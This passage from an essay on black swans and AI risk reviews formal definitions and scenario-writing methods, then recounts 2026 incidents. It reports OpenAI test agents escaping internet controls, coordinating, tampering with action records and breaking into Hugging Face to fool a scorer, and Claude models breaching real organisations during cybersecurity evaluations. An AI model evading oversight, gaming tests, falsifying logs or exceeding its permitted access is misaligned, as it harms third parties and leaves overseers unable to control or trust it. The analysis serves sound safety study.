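The robot takes the short cut, and the gap is 8 − (−0.1) = 8.1 dollars a trip. The model also overestimates the short cut's real-world value by 10.1 dollars, but Jin and Lee treat that error as a separate quantity because their definition compares two policies in the real world.

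This definition misses some of what Taleb meant. Suppose the main road crosses the same line with the same risk of a collision. Its true value is then about −2.1 dollars, so the short cut is the better route and the gap is zero. The collision would be just as costly and unexpected, but the definition would not count it. A large gap can also come from an ordinary mistake, such as underrating a route that is slightly better every day for years.

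A deeper problem is that the definition gives the model and the world the same list of states, so only the model's probabilities and rewards can be wrong. It can represent a collision that developers dismissed, but it has no separate way to represent one they never conceived of. The events it describes are therefore closer to grey swans. Jin and Lee say they also mean to cover unknown unknowns, and that many black swans become merely rare events once people partly understand them.

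They consider jailbreaks, prompts that get around a language model's safety rules, a perfect illustration. But they report that new jailbreaks often appear within days of a fix. A developer who knows this should expect another one soon, even without knowing how it will work.

### Are such gaps inevitable?

Jin and Lee argue that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems. They adapt a theorem that, for any environment with at least three states and two steps, somebody can construct a distorted model whose best policy would be catastrophic in reality. This proves only that such a model is possible, not that every model is distorted in this way.

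A further result sets a minimum for the gap. The robot's model overestimates the value of the short cut by 10.1 dollars, estimates the main road correctly and puts the short cut 2 dollars ahead, so the gap must be at least 10.1 − 2 = 8.1 dollars. The calculation is right, but it assumes from the start that the model's estimate for the short cut is badly wrong.

They also point out that AI researchers disagree about extreme risks, so at least one side must be wrong. But the side in charge might be right, and people with mistaken beliefs can still choose a good policy.

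Jin and Lee's historical evidence is stronger. Researchers discovered that tiny changes to an image could fool an image-recognition system. They then found that attacks could also use physical objects or hidden "backdoors" planted during training. According to Jin and Lee, people thought each kind of attack unlikely or impractical until somebody demonstrated it. This record is a good reason to expect more surprises, though it does not prove that every system will suffer a catastrophic one.

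### Learning from small failures

Jin and Lee propose making AI safety antifragile, by which they mean that it improves through exposure to new threats. They describe a fast cycle, in which developers look for the best policy in their current model, and a slow cycle, in which the whole field revises the model as people discover new attacks and failures. The system is antifragile if the average gap falls over time and fragile if it rises.

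Taleb and Douady defined antifragility by how gains and losses respond to variability, so the word has a different meaning here. The new measure can also count a system as antifragile while its gap is growing, because it uses the running average. If the gap is 10 in the first year, then 2, 4 and 5, the running average falls from 10 to 6, 5.3 and 5.25, even though the gap has more than doubled since the second year.

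It is also hard to apply, because someone has to know the best policy in the real world. Jin and Lee let researchers use the best model they can build instead, but that model will leave out whatever nobody has thought of. They accept that measurement is difficult and that reliably shrinking the gap is an open problem.

Jin and Lee's practical advice does not depend on the mathematics. They are suspicious of any developer who claims to have passed "the" robustness test. They advise developers to keep testing after release, invite outsiders to attack their systems, and replace fixed benchmarks with ones that add new attacks. They also suggest a shared catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, like the one for ordinary software, and say that dangerous tests should take place in simulations or on a small scale, where people can recover from a failure.

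This should work well when small failures resemble large ones. A developer who finds ten jailbreaks in a sandbox will probably be better prepared for the eleventh. But a system that could tell when it was in a sandbox might fail only outside it, and then more sandbox testing would not reveal those failures.

### Dark Speculation

People can only test for a danger that somebody has imagined. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose making imagining dangers a regular job and connecting it with insurance. They start from what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing on record.

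Their model is an American programme for terrorism insurance. It asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. Nothing of the kind had ever happened. Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI, in a repeating cycle:

1. An agency writes a detailed story about one catastrophe.
2. A group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost.
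3. Meanwhile, they revise their estimates for disasters that have really happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into one figure for the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figure.
6. It writes another story and starts again.

Each story describes who acts, in what order, and when someone could have prevented the disaster. In one, a terrorist gets an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it through New York subway cars carrying 5,000 people. Writing out these steps suggests ways to intervene, such as warning the authorities when someone asks an AI system to design a nerve agent.

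An event's expected yearly cost is its yearly rate multiplied by its average cost. Suppose familiar AI accidents happen once every five years and cost 1 billion dollars each, or 200 million a year. Two stories describe new disasters. The underwriters estimate that the first has a 1-in-100 chance each year and would cost 50 billion, which adds 500 million a year. They estimate that the second has a 1-in-1,000 chance and would cost 400 billion, which adds 400 million. The total is then 1.1 billion a year. An analyst who wrote no stories but still noticed a quarter of the extra risk would put the total at 425 million.

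All this depends on the underwriters' estimates. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers estimated how much they would lose, not how likely the attack was, so it is no evidence that they can judge the probability of an unprecedented event. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that the errors average zero, which the studies of overconfidence give little reason to expect.

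Detail also makes a scenario's probability harder to use. A bomb on a particular street corner at 11 a.m. is almost impossible, so its probability is useful only if the scenario stands for a class of similar attacks. If the class is too narrow, the estimate will be too low, and if two classes overlap, the same danger will be counted twice.

Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, so that an underwriter can give a frightening story a low probability. They worry that otherwise an anxious group might exaggerate one disaster enough to get a useful technology banned. This sensible precaution would apply equally to a story that made a real danger look too mild.

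### Scenarios nobody writes

The method produces no estimate for catastrophes that nobody has imagined, so the published figure leaves them out. Carpenter and colleagues describe these events as known to God alone. Each new story turns one of them into an imagined event, but the researchers admit that analysts who use the method may become overconfident and underestimate the ones that remain.

The stories could give a rough idea of how much that is. If the fiftieth story adds as much expected loss as the fifth, the list is probably far from complete. If new stories add almost nothing, either the list is nearly complete or the writers have run out of ideas. Carpenter and colleagues recommend varied teams because writers tend to imagine disasters like those they already know.

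A hostile AI system might also prefer a plan that nobody had written about. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories secret, though this would make warnings harder to share. They expect AI systems to help write the stories, which might extend the list beyond what people could imagine. But if the systems were strongly uncontainable, underwriters might be unable to judge the results.

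### Can a predicted catastrophe be a black swan?

Bostrom, Ord and others have warned of an AI catastrophe in print for decades. Runde thinks a black swan has to be an event that people had not imagined. By that definition, an AI catastrophe cannot be a black swan for anybody who has read these warnings.

A defender of the label could reply that Taleb requires only that nothing in the past *convincingly* point to the event. Sceptics are unconvinced by the warnings because these rest mostly on argument rather than precedent. But for a sceptic who has considered the catastrophe and dismissed it, the event would be a grey swan, or a black swan only in Aven's wider sense.

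The online forum LessWrong, where many people discuss the dangers of AI, defines black swans more widely still. Its entry on the term includes any high-impact event that is hard to predict, even a fairly likely one, and any event that a model leaves out. An AI catastrophe would easily qualify, and so would Covid.

People who think the catastrophe very unlikely can call it a "grey swan." Someone who accepts Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 would see it as more like a "gray rhino" if governments ignored it. Choosing between the terms therefore requires judging the probability, which is what people disagree about most.

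Another answer is that people have foreseen the kind of event but not the pathway. Carpenter and colleagues quote an earlier paper on testing AI systems, which says it is difficult to anticipate every plausible pathway to extreme risk. Carpenter and colleagues think it is impossible. People may be like the chess novice, who can predict the result but not any of the moves.

As with Covid, how much this leaves unforeseen depends on whether knowing the missing detail would change how people prepare. Tighter checks at biological laboratories might stop an engineered disease but would not protect a power grid from attack. A reliable way to shut down an AI system could help in both cases, provided the system could not disable the shutdown mechanism first.

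Vague warnings also deserve less credit than precise ones. Someone who predicts that AI will somehow cause a disaster can claim to have foreseen any disaster involving AI. After a disaster, people could easily pick out the closest of hundreds of published scenarios and wonder why nobody had listened.

The term "outside-context problem" fits the general threat from AI badly, because people already have a concept of it, like the islanders who had heard rumours of iron ships. The term would fit a catastrophe caused by a method as incomprehensible to people now as an air conditioner would have been in the eleventh century. But an AI system could do enormous damage by hacking or spreading disease, which people understand well.

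The description "foreseen in kind but not in pathway" is the most accurate of these, because the warnings identify the kind of catastrophe but don't cover every pathway to it. A particular pathway could still be a black swan for the people responsible for stopping it.

### Taleb on the AI boom

Taleb warned in February 2026 of a large stock-market fall connected with AI. Kniazhevich (2026) interviewed him in Miami at an event hosted by Universa, an investment firm that Taleb advises. Taleb expected bankruptcies among software companies and thought today's AI leaders might not be the ones to profit, since later rivals often displace pioneers. A few AI-linked companies had driven much of the recent rise in share prices, which left the main indexes vulnerable.

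He thought the rise might continue for a while and gave no date for a crash. He told Kniazhevich that the danger was "not a small correction" but a large fall, and that investors always needed protection because such falls are hard to predict. He had a commercial interest in this advice because Universa specializes in such protection, although he has given much the same advice for years.

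## 2023 to 2026: Surprises from AI systems and how institutions prepared

AI forecasters and developers have written down many of their expectations, so people can compare them with what happened without relying on memory. These records include forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do and companies' plans for dealing with dangerous ones.

### Forecasts of progress

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament estimated the risk of extinction and also the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put that chance at about 2 per cent and experts at about 9 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove that 2 per cent was unreasonable, but the experts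 had given the result about four times the probability. The institute said in 2026 that recent test results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

Scores rose more steeply on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading AI models scored 0.50 per cent. Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard set-up. The first score was a poor guide to the second because a system can score close to zero whether it is almost able to solve the games or nowhere near. But the foundation had certainly imagined a high score, since it offers prizes for beating its tests.

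Forecasters also sometimes expect advances too early. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals are still training them. Kokotajlo co-wrote a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. Within a year, he said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and moved his own forecast dates later.

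Forecasters can answer only questions someone thinks to ask, so two accidents that came to light in July 2026 are a better test of what people fail to imagine.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. It ran them as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and left off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

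OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack.

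The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents soon found a way to produce correct answers by cheating, but they inferred from published descriptions of the test that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

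People had described much of this in advance. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system scores well in a way its developers did not intend. A decade ago, OpenAI published an example in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Yudkowsky's noughts-and-crosses program, which gets onto the internet to beat its opponent, follows the same pattern. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), its first plan for catastrophic risks, even mentions the danger of a model "hacking military or industrial systems as well as OpenAI infrastructure".

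Cooperation between agents on this scale was more surprising. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had wrong when she joined the investigation. She had assumed that a few agents broke out separately, that reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled, and that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks. She did not expect them to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to go to great lengths to tamper with records of their actions.

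Cooperation made the agents much more dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a break-in requires three discoveries and that each agent has a 1-in-100 chance of making each one. If a thousand agents work alone, there is only about a 0.1 per cent chance that any of them makes all three. If they share what they find, the group has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of making all three. Someone who had correctly estimated what one agent could do would still have badly underestimated what a thousand could do together. People had foreseen this kind of attack but not the pathway it took, and in this case knowing the pathway would have changed how they prepared.

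### Safeguards and warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had useful safeguards but had not applied them to these tests. It monitored the written reasoning of many models during training and everyday work, but not during the tests that led to the attack. It later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product. It said its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

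The claim about monitoring relies partly on hindsight. During the investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour that had led to the attack. A fairer test would use the monitors as they were in June.

Monitoring also requires accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, an agent had disguised at least one command as another, though only on a small scale. OpenAI stated in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the final logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records, but they are a good reason not to rely on a single log.

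OpenAI blamed a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent agents, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. But these events were not independent, because a persistent agent with an impossible task will keep looking for a way round it, and other agents with impossible tasks have the same reason to join in. The test's builders had said some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI valued persistence in its models.

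OpenAI also had warnings but missed or failed to act on several of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led staff to a message board in the same kind of test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders handling the problem did not know how significant the messages were. In Aven's terms the danger was an unknown known, because some people in the company had seen signs of it but the decision-makers had not understood them.

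Some readers thought the accident should have been easy to avoid. One commenter on Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI had not just unplugged the internet, and another was puzzled at not being surprised. Fischhoff's experiments are a reason to discount these reactions. The June alert is better evidence that the accident could have been avoided, because staff investigated it before the attack, but how much weight it deserves depends on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

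### The breaches at Anthropic

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, across three incidents, in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. The earliest runs were in April. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations before publishing, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

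The cause was simpler than at OpenAI. The models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that ran the test environment. In one incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real website.

The oldest of the three models carried on after recognizing that its target was real. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing malicious software would be wrong if the internet was real, but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. The newest stopped once it recognized that its target was real. Anthropic saw a hint that more advanced models behave better, but cautioned that three incidents are not a controlled experiment.

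Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had already reported both faults before it found them in the models. In April the company had also begun a large security effort, which moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment.

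The omission resembles the port's missing row for tsunamis. The test seemed safe because its targets were fictional, so the planners looked for danger elsewhere. Checking beforehand that the internet connection is closed is an ordinary precaution, and Anthropic listed it among the measures that could have prevented the breaches.

Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, and reading a few afterwards would probably not have revealed the problem. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. A reviewer would have had to read more than 15,000 to have an even chance.

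On 30 July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), but a month later it blamed both. In a later assessment, it admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It has since expanded those checks to include a faulty test that has no permitted solution. As with the Cascadia earthquake, people could measure the danger once they knew to look for it.

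Anthropic also investigated a possible cause by training a model on 80 flawed exercises that made cheating possible. In simulations partly based on that summer's incidents, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. The experiment supports the idea that rewarding cheating in training can lead to much worse behaviour, but Anthropic designed the simulations after the incidents, when it knew what it was trying to reproduce.

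### Plans for risks that nobody has listed

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that can act on their own. OpenAI called this list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns". Aleksander Madry, who led the work, described these to the US Senate as risks "that we might not yet realize we should be tracking".

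OpenAI chose the four categories as "tripwires", the smallest set of warning signs that would cover every catastrophe it could reasonably envision. A tripwire can also work for a disaster nobody has envisioned, if that disaster requires one of the same abilities. For example, a new way to black out a city might still require skill at hacking. Testing a port against high water, whatever the cause, works the same way. Both methods can miss a disaster that involves none of the abilities or conditions being tested.

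OpenAI held a public competition to look for further risks, described in *Frontier risk and preparedness*. It offered $25,000 in credits for its models to each of up to ten entrants with the best ideas about preventing catastrophic misuse. But a competition can find only what its entrants imagine. In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry argued that some unknown unknowns would never occur to people thinking in a room, and would appear only when the public used the models. Releasing models to the public is a good way to discover unexpected uses, but it could not have revealed the danger in July, because OpenAI was never going to release the model mainly responsible.

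In April 2025 OpenAI revised the framework and cut the tracked risks to three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. One requirement was that a risk be measurable, which rules out any danger nobody has described. OpenAI put other concerns on a separate list for research, including models that work alone for long periods and models that undermine safeguards. Both are close to what happened in July 2026, so OpenAI had thought of the main elements but did not track them as separate risks.

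Government rules also vary in how far they extend beyond named risks. Fry explains that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate the risks from intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". That duty doesn't cover unforeseeable misuse, but providers must also monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents, which they can do without having predicted the cause.

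The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also requires them to look for others. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose useless measures if they act early but may act too late if they wait for proof. The report also discusses layers of defence and the resilience of society, which do not depend on a complete list of risks.

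Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets broad goals, such as preventing anyone from stealing or sabotaging its models. Protection against theft is useful no matter who the thief is. But broad goals can still leave gaps, as they did when the company neglected evaluations.

Naming a threat does not guarantee protection either. Anthropic had long listed biological weapons as a danger and built filters to stop its models from helping anyone make them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover those chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Thresholds for dangerous abilities are also limited, because developers have to test a model at full strength to find out whether it has crossed one. OpenAI and Anthropic were both running such tests when their models broke into real systems.

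### Reporting, pausing and recovering

Incident reporting had the clearest success of 2026. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July while investigating an alert of its own, and disclosed it the next day. Anthropic then searched its records and, on 24 July, found its own breaches, which had gone unnoticed for about three months.

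The same sequence reflects badly on Anthropic's monitoring. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar told the company that nothing in its response suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the breaches. Reporting also depends on victims or developers noticing something, so public databases, such as the incident monitor behind OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), can include only events that have come to light.

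Reports are more useful when outsiders can check them, but companies can limit what the outsiders examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the METR and Redwood researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. The warnings of May and June therefore got much less independent scrutiny than the attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report, although the researchers stated that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions was removed.

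A developer can pause work without understanding exactly what has gone wrong. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped using the model responsible, paused one kind of training for models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. These pauses show that companies can stop valuable work, at least for a while, but both companies acted too late to prevent the break-ins.

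An earlier pause is better evidence of what stopping can achieve. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training exercises for about a month because staff could no longer check new ones fast enough. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10 per cent of the exercises and withdrew those exercises until they were fixed. Some flawed exercises still got through, in part because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

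For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when the people on call needed a reason to stop the test. If a pause cost 100,000 dollars and prevented a 50-million-dollar accident whenever the alert was genuine, pausing would be worthwhile as long as more than 1 alert in 500 was genuine. This calculation requires rough estimates of how often alerts are genuine and how much an accident would cost, but not knowledge of what the agents are doing.

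The new controls did not prevent another escape. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and within days announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. In the spring and summer, almost eight weeks had passed between the first observed case of forbidden internet access and the investigation that ended the tests. The faster response is encouraging, but it is only one case.

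These pauses were also voluntary. In February 2026 Anthropic had dropped a pledge to halt development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, saying it might fall behind a competitor that carried on. By August it was calling for a way to coordinate the pace of development across the industry and verify that companies complied. Without one, a company that stops because of an unexplained danger loses ground to its rivals, which may run into the same danger.

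There is less evidence about recovery, but some general defences worked. Mythos 5's booby-trapped software ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so that it was available. The public registry where it appeared then removed it automatically, because the registry's defences scan for malicious software regardless of who wrote it. Hugging Face detected the attack and had replaced some of the stolen credentials before it knew where the attackers came from. All these systems could be repaired, so the incidents provide little evidence about recovery from a catastrophe that damaged the institutions doing the repairs.

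Most of these measures depend on somebody noticing that something is wrong. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers warn better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Cotra points out that the agents in July were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. She wrote in August that within six months agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, and she was not sure that developers would get another warning as clear as July's. Researchers can check her forecast in early 2027 by testing whether agents have this ability. Finding no such operation would not show that she was wrong, because a successful one would be hard to detect.
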